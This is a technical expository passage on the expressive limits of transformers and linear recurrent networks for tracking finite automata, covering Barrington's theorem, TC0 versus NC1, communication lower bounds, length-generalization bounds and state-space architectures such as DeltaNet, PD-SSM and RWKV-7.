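### Newer evidence on the learned mechanism

Merrill and Sabharwal measured how the depth that trained transformers need grows with the length of the string. They used the even permutations of five objects and trained networks with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million strings of up to 1,024 symbols. For each depth, they recorded the last position at which the best network was still at least 95 percent accurate. A straight line fits the results well (r² = 0.93):

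number of layers = 4.8 log₂(length) − 15.8.

Doubling the length therefore takes about five more layers, as expected if the networks combine functions in a tree. Merrill and Sabharwal infer that the networks learned a construction comparable to theirs but slightly less efficient, since theirs adds four layers per doubling. The slope alone doesn't establish this. In the range they tested, the trained networks did much better than the construction, which guarantees only 16 symbols for 24 layers, compared with about 310 on the fitted line. The constants also depend on the training setup. Liu and colleagues' seven-layer networks handled 100 symbols for the same group, with only three different permutations as input symbols, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's line predicts fewer than 30.

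In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) characterize the regular languages that transformers can learn from short strings and still recognize in longer ones. They start from C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting symbols and comparing the counts. Earlier work had proved a form of length generalization for every language that C-RASP can express, and experiments suggested that transformers fail on the others. Yang and colleagues determine exactly which regular languages C-RASP can express and give an algorithm that decides whether a given regular language is one of them.

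The boundary they find differs from the one between solvable and other automata. C-RASP can express neither the memory unit nor any counter modulo k, so it lacks both components of a solvable cascade, but it can compare totals of any size, which no finite automaton can do. In their experiments on a wide range of regular languages, whether C-RASP can express a language predicted success on longer strings better than earlier classifications did. In one of their example languages, strings are built from the blocks ab and bbaa, and in another, from ab and aabb. The two automata look very similar, but transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalized to strings of up to 150 for only one of the languages.

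These results are consistent with the parity failures. Comparing two totals works the same way for large numbers as for small ones, but a table of odd and even totals has no entry for a total that never occurred in training. The Krohn-Rhodes cascade therefore describes what a transformer can compute up to a given length, but it is not a reliable way to predict which solutions will still work on inputs longer than those in training. Brösamle and Eckstein make a similar distinction, saying that their own theorem overestimates what transformers learn in practice because automata are hard to train on.

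## Automata that fixed-depth transformers cannot simulate

A transformer can simulate any automaton on an input of T symbols with about log₂ T layers by composing the automaton's transition functions in pairs. Solvable automata need only a constant number of layers. A constant number is not enough for the other automata if the standard conjecture about Boolean circuits is true, but that conjecture is unproven.

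### The five-object automaton

An automaton can track the order of five objects, A to E, in a row. Each input symbol names two places, and the automaton swaps the objects in those places. Its state is the current order, so it has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 states. It has ten input symbols, one for each pair of places.

The order of the swaps matters. Starting from ABCDE, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives BCADE. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE. A network therefore can't find the final arrangement just by counting how often each swap occurs.

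For a recurrent network this is an ordinary automaton. Minsky's construction simulates it on strings of any length with 1,200 threshold units.

Papers on language models usually call the task the S₅ word problem, where S₅ is the group of all permutations of five objects. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), it captures abilities such as following a program that assigns variables to one another, as in (x, y) = (y, x). *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses a visual version, in which a network must follow five tangled lines across an image and colour the whole of each line to match its start.

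### From transformers to threshold circuits

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a class of circuits contains a separate circuit for each input length n. Two classes matter here:

- TC0 contains the functions that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A gate can have any number of inputs, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.
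- NC1 contains the functions that circuits of depth O(log n) can compute with gates of at most two inputs.

Every function in TC0 is also in NC1, because a circuit of logarithmic depth can count n bits and so replace a majority gate.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer that has a fixed number of layers and stores each number in O(log n) bits. Attention is the difficult part of the proof, because each position takes a weighted average over the whole string. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that threshold circuits can do the necessary sums and divisions in constant depth. The feed-forward network is easier because it works on one position at a time. Each layer therefore adds constant depth, and since the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit has constant depth.

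### Barrington's theorem

Barrington proved in 1989 that the five-object problem is complete for NC1, meaning that it belongs to NC1 and that constant-depth circuits can translate every other NC1 problem into it. The five-object problem belongs to NC1 because a circuit can combine the swaps in pairs, and combining two permutations takes a circuit of constant size.

The other half of the theorem is more surprising, since it means that rearranging five objects in a row is enough to carry out any computation in NC1. The proof turns a circuit into a list of instructions. Each instruction reads one input bit and applies one of two permutations, depending on the bit. The whole list leaves the objects in their original order if the circuit outputs 0, and moves them by a chosen five-cycle, a permutation that sends all five places round in a single loop, if it outputs 1.

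The list is built up gate by gate:

1. For a single input bit, one instruction is enough. It applies the five-cycle if the bit is 1 and does nothing if it is 0.
2. For NOT, add the reverse of the five-cycle at the end. The objects now return to their places if the original output was 1, and move if it was 0. The last instruction can absorb this extra permutation, so the list gets no longer.
3. For AND, take a list that produces the five-cycle α for the first input and a list that produces β for the second. Run the first list, then the second, then undo the first, then undo the second.
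4. OR is a combination of AND and NOT.

The AND step works because of what happens when one input is 0. Its list then does nothing, and the other list and its reversal cancel. If both inputs are 1, the result is α, β, α reversed, β reversed, which mathematicians call a commutator. The commutator must itself be a five-cycle so that it can serve as an input to the next gate. Let α send the places round in the loop 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and let β use the loop 1, 3, 5, 4, 2:

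| Starting place | After α | After β | After undoing α | After undoing β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The result is the loop 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, which is another five-cycle. Relabelling the places turns any five-cycle into any other, so this one can be converted into whichever five-cycle the next gate requires.

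The instruction list for an AND gate is at most four times as long as the longer of its two input lists. A circuit of depth 10 therefore needs at most 4¹⁰ (about a million) instructions, and a circuit of depth c log₂ n needs at most n²ᶜ, which is polynomial in n. Each instruction applies an even permutation, which can always be written as exactly four swaps, so the five-object automaton can read the list directly.

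Solvable groups can't do this because repeatedly taking commutators eventually leaves only the identity. In a group where order doesn't matter, applying α, β, the inverse of α and the inverse of β always gives the identity, so even one AND is impossible. For permutations of four objects, commutators produce only even permutations, commutators of those produce only four permutations, and commutators of those four are all the identity. ANDs can therefore nest only two deep. With five objects, commutators of even permutations produce all 60 even permutations again, so ANDs can nest to any depth.

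If a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision could track the five objects on strings of every length, so could TC0 circuits. To compute any function in NC1, one could then write out Barrington's list for the input bits and pass it to the TC0 circuit. Every function in NC1 would therefore be in TC0, and the two classes would be equal. If they differ, no such transformer exists.

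### Whether TC0 and NC1 differ

The question was still open in early December 2026. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (November 2026) calls the inequality a standard conjecture, and Yang and colleagues call the question a 40-year-old open problem.

AI systems settled several other questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but not whether TC0 equals NC1. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), published in October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles concerns TC0 and NC1. In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

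Proofs that circuits must be large still cover only circuits much weaker than those in TC0. *Topology inside NC¹* (2026) places the frontier of these proofs at ACC0, whose circuits have constant depth and can count modulo a fixed number but have no majority gates. Even for circuits with only three layers of AND and OR gates, a four-decade barrier stood until 2026, when OpenAI found an explicit function that needs more than 2^(c√n) gates for every constant c (*Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness*, 2026).

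The limit on transformers does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, whose refutation Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis concerns the time needed to solve satisfiability problems, and neither Barrington's theorem nor the TC0 bound assumes it.

### Depth, width and chain of thought

The limit is about growth, so it doesn't stop a particular transformer from tracking five objects on short strings. Seven layers are enough for 100 symbols. In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal compare three ways to give a transformer more resources as the string gets longer, and conclude that adding depth is the most efficient:

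| What grows with the length T | Enough for five objects | Not enough if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | About log₂ T, up to a constant factor | Any fixed number |
| Width | Exponential | Any polynomial in T |
| Tokens written before the answer | T | O(log T) |

Polynomial width doesn't help because TC0 already allows circuits of any polynomial size. A wide transformer can use fewer layers by looking up longer blocks in a table, but the table grows exponentially with the length of the block. To handle 1,000 swaps in three rounds, the transformer has to combine ten permutations at a time, which takes a table with 120¹⁰, or about 6 × 10²⁰, entries. Combining them in pairs takes ten rounds, but each table needs only 14,400 entries.

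The conjecture implies only that the number of layers can't stay constant as T grows, not that log₂ T layers are necessary. With polynomial width, a lookup table can cover blocks whose length grows with log T, which reduces the number of rounds to the order of log T / log log T. This reduction is very small at practical sequence lengths.

A chain of thought is a sequence of tokens that the transformer writes and then reads as additional input. For the five-object automaton, the transformer can write the current order after every swap. Each new order depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so a fixed number of layers can compute it. Tracking 1,000 swaps this way takes 1,000 sequential passes through the network.

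A transformer that writes a chain of thought of only O(log T) tokens is still in TC0. With a fixed vocabulary, the number of possible chains of that length is polynomial in T. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether the transformer would have written each token after the ones before it. If the transformer always picks its most likely token, exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer.

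Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, prove that with longer chains of thought, a fixed-depth transformer can simulate ordinary algorithms running on a machine with random-access memory. A program that takes t steps on an input of length n needs O(t log²(n + t)) tokens, if the transformer's width can grow with log²(n + t). Earlier constructions simulated the program by way of a Turing machine and needed on the order of t² tokens.

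### Random strings are as hard as any others

The worst-case limit for the five-object problem doesn't depend on a few rare strings, because any string can be converted into a random one. Given a string of permutations g₁, g₂, …, g_T, we choose random permutations r₁, …, r_T, then replace g₁ with g₁r₁ and every later gᵢ with rᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢrᵢ. The new string is completely random. When its permutations are multiplied, each rᵢ except the last cancels with its inverse, so the product is the old product followed by r_T, which is easy to undo.

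If a TC0 circuit were right on 90 percent of random strings, one could therefore build a larger circuit that is right on every string by running the original on many random versions of the input and taking the most common answer. The runs can happen in parallel, so the larger circuit is also in TC0.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites a stronger result by Miles and Viola for the 60 even permutations of five objects. On long random strings, TC0 circuits do essentially no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. This again requires TC0 and NC1 to differ, since otherwise some TC0 circuit would always be right.

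He and colleagues tested the prediction on small transformers, most with four layers, and strings of 8 to 128 permutations. Transformers that wrote the running product after each permutation solved strings of every length. Those trained to answer directly were accurate on short strings, but their accuracy collapsed at a length that increased with the number of layers. Writing a chain of intermediate steps shorter than the string wasn't enough to solve the task.

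They also erased the chains of transformers trained to use them, and accuracy dropped to chance. This is weaker evidence for the limit, because the drop occurred on every group they tried, including groups that a single pass can handle. A network trained with a chain may never learn to solve the task without one.

### Bounds that need no unproved assumption

A short communication argument proves a limit on one-layer transformers without relying on any conjecture. Suppose the transformer gives its answer at an end marker, which is the same for every string. In each attention head, the end marker receives a weighted sum of vectors, divided by the sum of the weights. Because there is only one layer, each symbol's contribution to these sums depends only on the symbol and its position.

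Suppose two people, Alice and Bob, each hold some of the symbols. Alice adds up the contributions of her symbols and sends Bob the totals, which are d + 1 numbers for a head with vectors of d entries. Bob adds the contributions of his own symbols and computes the transformer's answer. With H heads and p bits per number, Alice's message has H(d + 1)p bits. This transformer cannot perform any task that requires a longer message.

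Composing two functions is such a task. The string contains a table of a function f and a table of a function g, both on the numbers 1 to n, and the answer should be g(f(1)). Alice has the table of g and Bob has the table of f. Bob could use the same message to find the answer for every possible value of f(1), so the message must determine the whole of g. It follows that

H(d + 1)p ≥ n log₂ n.

With 16-bit numbers, Alice has to send at least 623 numbers for n = 1,000, and about 1.25 million for n = 1,000,000.

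The same method gives a bound for the five-object automaton if Alice and Bob take alternate symbols. Divide the string into blocks of four. In each block, Alice makes the same swap twice, and so does Bob:

1. Alice swaps places 1 and 2 to encode a 1, or places 4 and 5 to encode a 0.
2. Bob swaps places 2 and 3 in the one block he wants to read. In all other blocks he swaps places 4 and 5.
3. If either of them uses places 4 and 5, all the swaps in the block cancel. If neither does, the block moves three objects.

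The final order therefore shows Alice's bit in the block that Bob chose. He could choose any block after receiving her message, so the message must contain all T/4 of her bits. A one-layer transformer that tracks the five objects thus needs H(d + 1)p ≥ T/4, however large its feed-forward network is. For a million swaps and 16-bit numbers, H(d + 1) must be at least 15,625.

This bound depends on only three of the places, so it also applies to some solvable automata. It doesn't apply to parity, where order is irrelevant and Alice can just send the number of 1s. So one layer is too few for many automata that two or three layers can simulate.

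The argument fails at the second layer, where the vector at each position can depend on both people's symbols. Chen, Peng and Wu (2025) overcame this difficulty for decoders, transformers in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. They proved that for any fixed L, a decoder with L layers needs width at least some fixed power of n to compose L functions given in an input of n tokens. With one more layer, a much smaller width is enough.

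Their functions get larger as the input grows, so the task isn't a single finite automaton, and the theorem doesn't settle the five-object problem. An unconditional proof that no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can track five objects would be a breakthrough, because it would prove that TC0 and NC1 differ. A transformer that wide can use one attention layer to collect the whole string in a single vector, and its feed-forward networks can then run any TC0 circuit.

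General communication models, two of which Altabaa and colleagues compare, don't provide such a proof either. One measures how much information must pass from the beginning of a string to the rest. For permutations of five objects, this is only their current order, which takes seven bits. The other counts rounds of messages between many machines, and a constant number of rounds is enough for everything in NC1. Both models allow unlimited computation between messages, so neither measures the computation needed to combine the permutations.

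### Precision and types of attention

A transformer with less precise numbers or a simpler kind of attention can't even compute parity, and the proofs don't rely on a conjecture. Such a transformer can't simulate the five-object automaton either, because that automaton can compute parity. If every 1 swaps the first two objects and every 0 leaves the order unchanged, the final order shows whether the number of 1s is odd.

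*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking* sorts regular languages into four nested classes and illustrates each with a kind of assignment in a program:

| Class | What the automaton can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Write a value once and never change it | let x = 4 |
| Star-free | Overwrite a value | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| Solvable | Update a value from itself | x = x + 5, counted modulo a fixed number |
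| All regular languages | Exchange values | (x, y) = (y, x) |

An R-trivial language has an automaton that never returns to a state after leaving it. One example is the set of strings that contain an a and, somewhere later, a b. Its automaton stays in the first state until it reads an a, stays in the second until it reads a b, and then remains in the third. The memory unit is star-free but not R-trivial, because it can store one value, then another, then the first again. Parity is solvable but not star-free.

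The class that a transformer can recognize depends on how one models its attention:

| Model of attention | Regular languages it can recognize | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, fixed precision throughout | Exactly the R-trivial ones | No |
| Softmax, fixed precision except inside attention | Some but not all star-free ones | No |
| Masked hard attention, one position per head | Exactly the star-free ones | No |
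| Averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision | Exactly the solvable ones, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Yes |

In masked hard attention, each head attends only to the earlier position with the highest score. Because it retrieves a single vector, it can find the latest a or b but can't sum over the whole string. The result also depends on how the model breaks ties. Yang and colleagues note that if the head always picks the leftmost position tied for the highest score, the class of languages the model can recognize shrinks to the R-trivial languages.

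Averaging hard attention instead averages over all positions with the highest score. It can therefore count the 1s in a string, as in the one-layer solution for parity, and logarithmic precision is enough to store the count. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* shows that eight layers are then enough to count modulo any prime, and combines these counters with memory units to simulate all solvable automata. The same upper limit holds for softmax attention with logarithmic precision, but it is unknown whether such transformers can recognize every solvable language.

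With fixed precision, the transformer can no longer represent the total number of 1s. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give an intuitive reason for the restriction to R-trivial languages. A transformer stores vectors for all the symbols it has read, and it can add vectors but not remove them. The first row of the table also depends on how the arithmetic is done. If the computer adds floating-point numbers from left to right and rounds after each addition, fixed-precision softmax attention can recognize some star-free languages that are not R-trivial.

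Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories with the performance of small transformers and large language models, and none explained all the results. Hard-attention theories, for example, predict that transformers can't tell whether a string contains more 1s than 0s, but trained transformers learn this task and solve it on strings longer than those they were trained on.

Parity, by contrast, is easy according to the TC0 theory, but the transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained on it failed to fit even their training data. The researchers attribute this to optimization rather than a lack of expressive power. Liu and colleagues' transformers did learn parity on 100-bit strings, but they received the correct state at every position during training.

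Across all seven theories, predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. A correct prediction of failure may still rest on the wrong reason, as with theories that attribute failure on parity to limited expressive power.

The benchmark that accompanies *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* produced similar results, testing each of the four classes on sequences of up to 64,000 state changes. Transformers trained on its data failed to generalize to longer sequences even for R-trivial languages, which every model in the table can recognize. On the hardest class, they failed even at the lengths they were trained on. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the R-trivial and star-free tasks, but their accuracy fell sharply with length on the other two classes and came close to zero on the hardest problems.

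These results are consistent with the circuit limit but don't prove that it caused the errors. *Learning to Read Events* makes this point about S₅, because the limit concerns arbitrarily long strings and every test uses strings of bounded length.

### How long the training strings must be

Even when a transformer can recognize a language, short training strings may not determine the language. Two networks could agree on every string of up to 50 symbols but disagree on a longer one. How long must the training strings be to rule this out?

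If two deterministic automata with n₁ and n₂ states accept different languages, they disagree on some string of fewer than n₁ + n₂ symbols. This follows from the procedure for minimizing automata, which repeatedly splits the states into smaller groups. Each round of splitting takes into account strings one symbol longer and must produce at least one new group. Strings shorter than 240 symbols are therefore enough for a learner that considers only automata with at most 120 states.

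Transformers can also recognize languages that aren't regular, and this changes the answer. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of a program in C-RASP, the counting-based language equivalent to transformers with fixed precision except inside attention. This is true even for programs of depth two, and also for transformers with two or more layers.

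The proof uses equations in whole numbers, such as xy = z. A C-RASP program can check whether a string's letter counts solve a given system of such equations, so its language is empty if the system has no solution. If one could compute a length such that testing all strings up to it shows whether the language is empty, one could decide whether the system has a solution. But no algorithm can decide this for every system, which is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem.

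The difficulty arises even if the correct language is regular. The empty language has an automaton with one state, but a small C-RASP program may reject every string up to an extremely large length and then accept a longer one. Shorter training strings can't distinguish the two. A learner that prefers the simplest explanation would choose the empty language, even if the other program were correct.

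For transformers with fixed precision throughout, there is a computable bound on how long the training strings need to be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that strings of length exponential in the size of the equivalent program are sufficient, and that some programs require strings that long.

Henry and colleagues instead derive explicit bounds from the size of the transformer. They compare the learned transformer with the correct one by building an automaton that enters a special state when their outputs differ. Both transformers have fixed precision, so this automaton never returns to a state it has left. If it can reach the special state, it can do so in at most C steps, where C bounds the length of its longest chain of states. Two transformers that agree on all strings up to length C therefore agree on all strings.

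C is the smaller of two values. The first grows exponentially with the number of entries per attention head. The second depends on the number of layers and the size of the alphabet, and for two letters and a fixed precision it grows with the square of the number of layers.

Training on every string up to length C is usually impossible, so Henry and colleagues also calculate how many random strings are enough. Suppose the alphabet has two letters and C is 15. At each step, a random symbol moves the automaton to a new state with probability at least 1/2. This guarantees only a 1 in 32,768 chance of 15 such moves in a string of 15 symbols, but about a 57 percent chance in a string of 30. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of strings the bound requires by a factor of almost 19,000. In their experiments, training on a few long strings sometimes worked better than training on many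 short ones with the same total number of symbols.

These bounds concern whether the training data is enough to identify the weights that expressivity theorems prove exist. Both groups assume that the learner fits the training strings perfectly, which gradient descent may not do. The computable bounds also apply only to the weakest transformers in the table, which can recognize neither parity nor the memory unit.

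## State tracking in linear recurrent networks

An ordinary recurrent network can track five objects through any number of swaps, which a transformer of fixed depth can't do unless TC0 equals NC1. But the recurrent network has to go through a string one symbol at a time, even in training, when the whole string is available from the start. This makes it slow to train on long texts. Linear recurrent networks remove the obstacle by dropping the nonlinearity between steps. Some of them, such as S4 and Mamba, are better known as state-space models. Their update is

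hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)

The transition matrix A(xₜ) and the vector b(xₜ) may depend on the current symbol. Nonlinear functions still process each position between layers, as in a transformer. In many designs h is a matrix, and each of its columns follows this update.

Two steps in a row combine into one step of the same form:

A₂(A₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)h + (A₂b₁ + b₂)

A computer can combine the steps of a linear recurrent network in pairs, just as a transformer with logarithmic depth combines an automaton's functions. A threshold function between steps would make this shortcut impossible.

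### Automata as sets of matrices

Every deterministic automaton fits this form. The vector h is the one-hot code of the current state, b is zero, and each symbol has its own transition matrix, with a 1 in row q′ and column q if the symbol moves the automaton from q to q′. For parity, A(0) is the identity matrix, and A(1) has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). If h starts at (1, 0), the code for "even", reading the string 101 changes it to (0, 1), (0, 1) and then (1, 0), so the network ends in "even". For an automaton with n states, h needs only n entries, as in a second-order network.

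Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, used this construction to prove that a single layer with unrestricted matrices can recognize every regular language. Unrestricted matrices are expensive, though. Combining two of them takes about n³ multiplications, or two million for n = 128, while combining two diagonal matrices takes only n. Practical networks therefore restrict the matrices, and the restriction determines which automata they can simulate:

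| Transition matrices | Automata they can simulate | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, entries from 0 to 1 | Star-free | Layers depend on the automaton |
| Diagonal, entries from −1 to 1 | Also parity, but no counter modulo 3 | One entry for parity |
| Diagonal, complex entries | Solvable | One entry per counter, layers depend on the automaton |
| Products of reflections | All | One layer if every symbol permutes the states, otherwise up to 2ⁿ |
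| Diagonal plus one simple correction (RWKV-7) | All, in exact arithmetic | Four layers |
| One nonzero entry per column | All | One layer with n entries |

### Diagonal matrices

If the matrix is diagonal, each entry of the hidden state follows its own update, h → ah + b. Mamba keeps a between 0 and 1. This range allows a memory unit, since a = 1 and b = 0 keep the old value, and a = 0 and b = v replace it with v. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that networks with nonnegative matrix entries and finite precision can model exactly the star-free regular languages, the same class that transformers with masked hard attention can model.

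Parity isn't star-free, and a short argument shows why these networks fail on it. Suppose the input consists only of 1s, so that a and b are the same at every step:

1. Because a is not negative, the update never reverses the order of two values. Rounding doesn't reverse it either.
2. If the first step raises h or leaves it unchanged, no later step can lower it. If the first step lowers h, no later step can raise it.
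3. With finite precision, h has only finitely many possible values, so it eventually stops changing.
4. The next layer then receives a constant input, and the same argument applies to it.

The output of the whole network eventually stops changing, but the parity changes with every 1.

*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to non-diagonal matrices. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a factor by which the matrix scales some nonzero vector. A linear recurrent network can solve parity in finite precision only if the transition matrix of at least one layer has a negative or complex eigenvalue.

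A linear recurrent network can compute parity with a single number h and a matrix entry of −1, by changing h to 1 − h when the input is 1 and leaving it unchanged when the input is 0. Grazzi and colleagues allow negative entries in Mamba's matrices by replacing each entry s with 2s − 1, which does not increase computing time.

Negative entries still don't allow counting modulo 3. If a is negative, one update reverses the order of two values, and a second update restores it. On a constant input, each entry therefore eventually alternates between at most two values. Each further layer can at most double the length of this cycle, so the length is always a power of two and cannot be 3. Grazzi and colleagues prove the same limit for triangular matrices with real entries.

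Complex entries remove this limitation. Multiplying by a complex number of absolute value 1 rotates the state, and three rotations of 120 degrees return it to its starting point, so one complex entry can count modulo 3. Layers of such counters and memory units can simulate every solvable automaton, by the same Krohn-Rhodes decomposition used for transformers.

The five-object automaton isn't solvable, and networks with diagonal transition matrices can't simulate it at a fixed depth if TC0 and NC1 differ. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal prove this by writing the hidden state as a sum with one term per earlier symbol. Each term is that symbol's contribution multiplied by all the later transition matrices. Multiplying diagonal matrices only requires multiplying numbers, and TC0 circuits can do this and add up the terms. The same is true if the network uses one fixed matrix for every symbol, as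 in S4, because TC0 circuits can compute the matrix's powers. So these networks have the same limit as transformers, even though they are recurrent.

### Swaps as reflections

DeltaNet uses matrices that aren't diagonal but are still cheap to apply:

A = I − βkkᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and k is a vector of length 1. The network computes k and the number β from the current symbol. The matrix A leaves every vector perpendicular to k unchanged and multiplies k by 1 − β, so it is a reflection when β = 2.

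A swap of two objects is such a reflection. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, work out the case k = (1, −1)/√2. Applied to a hidden state of (3, 7), different values of β give:

| β | Rows of A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (3, 7) |
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2) | (5, 5) |
| 2 | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (7, 3) |

The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so it can merge the two values but can't exchange them. Grazzi and colleagues let β range from 0 to 2, which allows an eigenvalue of −1 and makes the exchange possible.

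With this change, one layer can track five objects if every input symbol swaps two of them. The hidden state starts as (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), and the vector k for each swap has 1/√2 and −1/√2 in the two positions being swapped and 0 elsewhere. The hidden state needs only five numbers, although the automaton has 120 states, because it stores the arrangement itself instead of a one-hot code for it. The output layers then have to decode the arrangement.

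β comes from a smooth function that approaches 2 and reaches it only through rounding. If β is 1.999, each swap shrinks the difference between the two values by 0.1 percent, and after 1,000 swaps of the same pair only 37 percent of it is left.

Permutations that move more objects need several reflections. To turn ABCDE into BCDEA, for example, one can swap places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5. Three reflections can't produce this permutation matrix. In five dimensions, each reflection leaves a four-dimensional set of vectors unchanged, so three reflections together leave at least a two-dimensional set unchanged. But this permutation leaves only the vectors with five equal entries unchanged, and they form a one-dimensional set. The 120 permutations of five objects need:

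| Reflections | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations | 1 | 10 | 35 | 50 | 24 |

*DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the network a fixed number of such factors per symbol, each with its own k and β. The running time grows in proportion to this number. The network can also spread a permutation over several input symbols, with one reflection for each.

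Grazzi and colleagues prove that one layer is enough for every automaton in which each symbol permutes the states. If a symbol moves at most k states, k − 1 reflections are enough. Other automata also need resets, which move several states to the same one. Reflections are reversible, so they can't erase the old state, but n factors with β = 1 can clear a hidden state with n entries. Using the Krohn-Rhodes decomposition, networks can combine permutations and resets to recognize every regular language, with at most 2ⁿ layers for an automaton with n states, or about a million layers for 20 states. Grazzi and colleagues conjecture that a better decomposition would reduce this bound to a number of layers proportional to n.

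### Sparse matrices and RWKV-7

A deterministic automaton's transition matrix has exactly one 1 in each column if no transitions are missing. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (Terzić, Menet and colleagues, 2025) builds this pattern into a network called PD-SSM. Each of its transition matrices is the product of a matrix P, which has a single 1 in every column, and a diagonal matrix D of complex numbers. Multiplying two such transition matrices gives another matrix with one nonzero entry per column, and amounts to composing two lists of n numbers, as in the logarithmic-depth transformer. This takes about n operations, which grows no faster with n than multiplying two diagonal matrices. One layer with n entries can therefore simulate every automaton with n states.

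Terzić and colleagues also prove that for some n-state automata, a single linear layer needs a state vector with at least n − 1 entries if each state has one fixed code. Suppose the codes v₁, …, vₙ had fewer than n − 1 entries. Then some weights c₁, …, cₙ, not all zero, would add up to 0 and satisfy c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ = 0. Every update of the form Ah + b preserves this relation. Some state p has a nonzero weight, and the automaton has a symbol that moves p to state 1 and every other state to state 2. After this symbol, the relation becomes c_p(v₁ − v₂) = 0, so states 1 and 2 would have the same code, but different states need different codes.

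In the worst case, a single linear layer is therefore much larger than a network of threshold units, which needs only on the order of √n neurons for a two-symbol alphabet. The bound is consistent with using five numbers to track the five-object automaton, because swaps never merge states. The bound holds only if each state has one code, since otherwise a single number of unlimited precision can record the whole input, and an exponentially large lookup table can convert that record into the correct output.

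PD-SSM is harder to train than a diagonal network because the position of the 1 in each column of P changes abruptly. Training therefore uses a smooth approximation to compute gradients. Producing P for every symbol also takes extra time and memory.

*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RWKV-7, whose transition matrix is a diagonal matrix plus a rank-one correction, a matrix whose columns are all multiples of a single vector. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that four layers of RWKV-7 or DeltaNet can simulate any weighted automaton with rational weights, and therefore any finite automaton. The first three layers collect the symbols in blocks and rewrite each block's total transition matrix as a product of the simple matrices that the architecture allows. The fourth layer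 multiplies these matrices. The proof assumes exact rational arithmetic. Although the network has only four layers, it is large in other respects, because the number of possible blocks grows exponentially with their length. Terzić and colleagues note that matrices of this type may need exponentially large linear layers.

A recurrent network can therefore simulate any finite automaton without a nonlinearity. The nonlinearity does matter for some tasks in which the number of states grows with the input. One example from Merrill, Jiang and colleagues is following a path through a list of arrows between numbered points, sorted by starting point. A nonlinear recurrent network can do this by storing the current point and updating it when it reads an arrow that starts there, but linear ones can't if a conjecture about circuit depth holds. In their experiments, all networks learned the task on graphs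 of up to 100 points, but only the nonlinear one stayed nearly perfect on graphs of up to 300. *M²RNN* (2026) puts nonlinear updates back into a language model, partly because of the limits of linear ones.

### Parity and permutations in trained networks

Grazzi and colleagues trained networks on parity strings of 3 to 40 bits and tested them on strings of 40 to 256 bits. When eigenvalues were limited to the range from 0 to 1, the best of three Mamba networks and the best of three DeltaNets were both close to random guessing. When the range was extended to run from −1 to 1, the best of each was perfect.

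Terzić and colleagues used the same lengths for a wider comparison of two-layer networks. The table shows the average accuracy over five runs. Random guessing gives 50 percent on parity and 20 percent on modular arithmetic:

| Network | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 54.5 | 38.1 |
| Complex diagonal matrices | 61.8 | 59.9 |
| DeltaNet, β up to 1 | 58.4 | 44.2 |
| DeltaNet, β up to 2 | 97.2 | 63.9 |
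| DeltaProduct with gates, β up to 2 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| RWKV-7 | 51.0 | 41.6 |
| PD-SSM | 99.9 | 96.2 |
| LSTM (nonlinear) | 100.0 | 99.9 |

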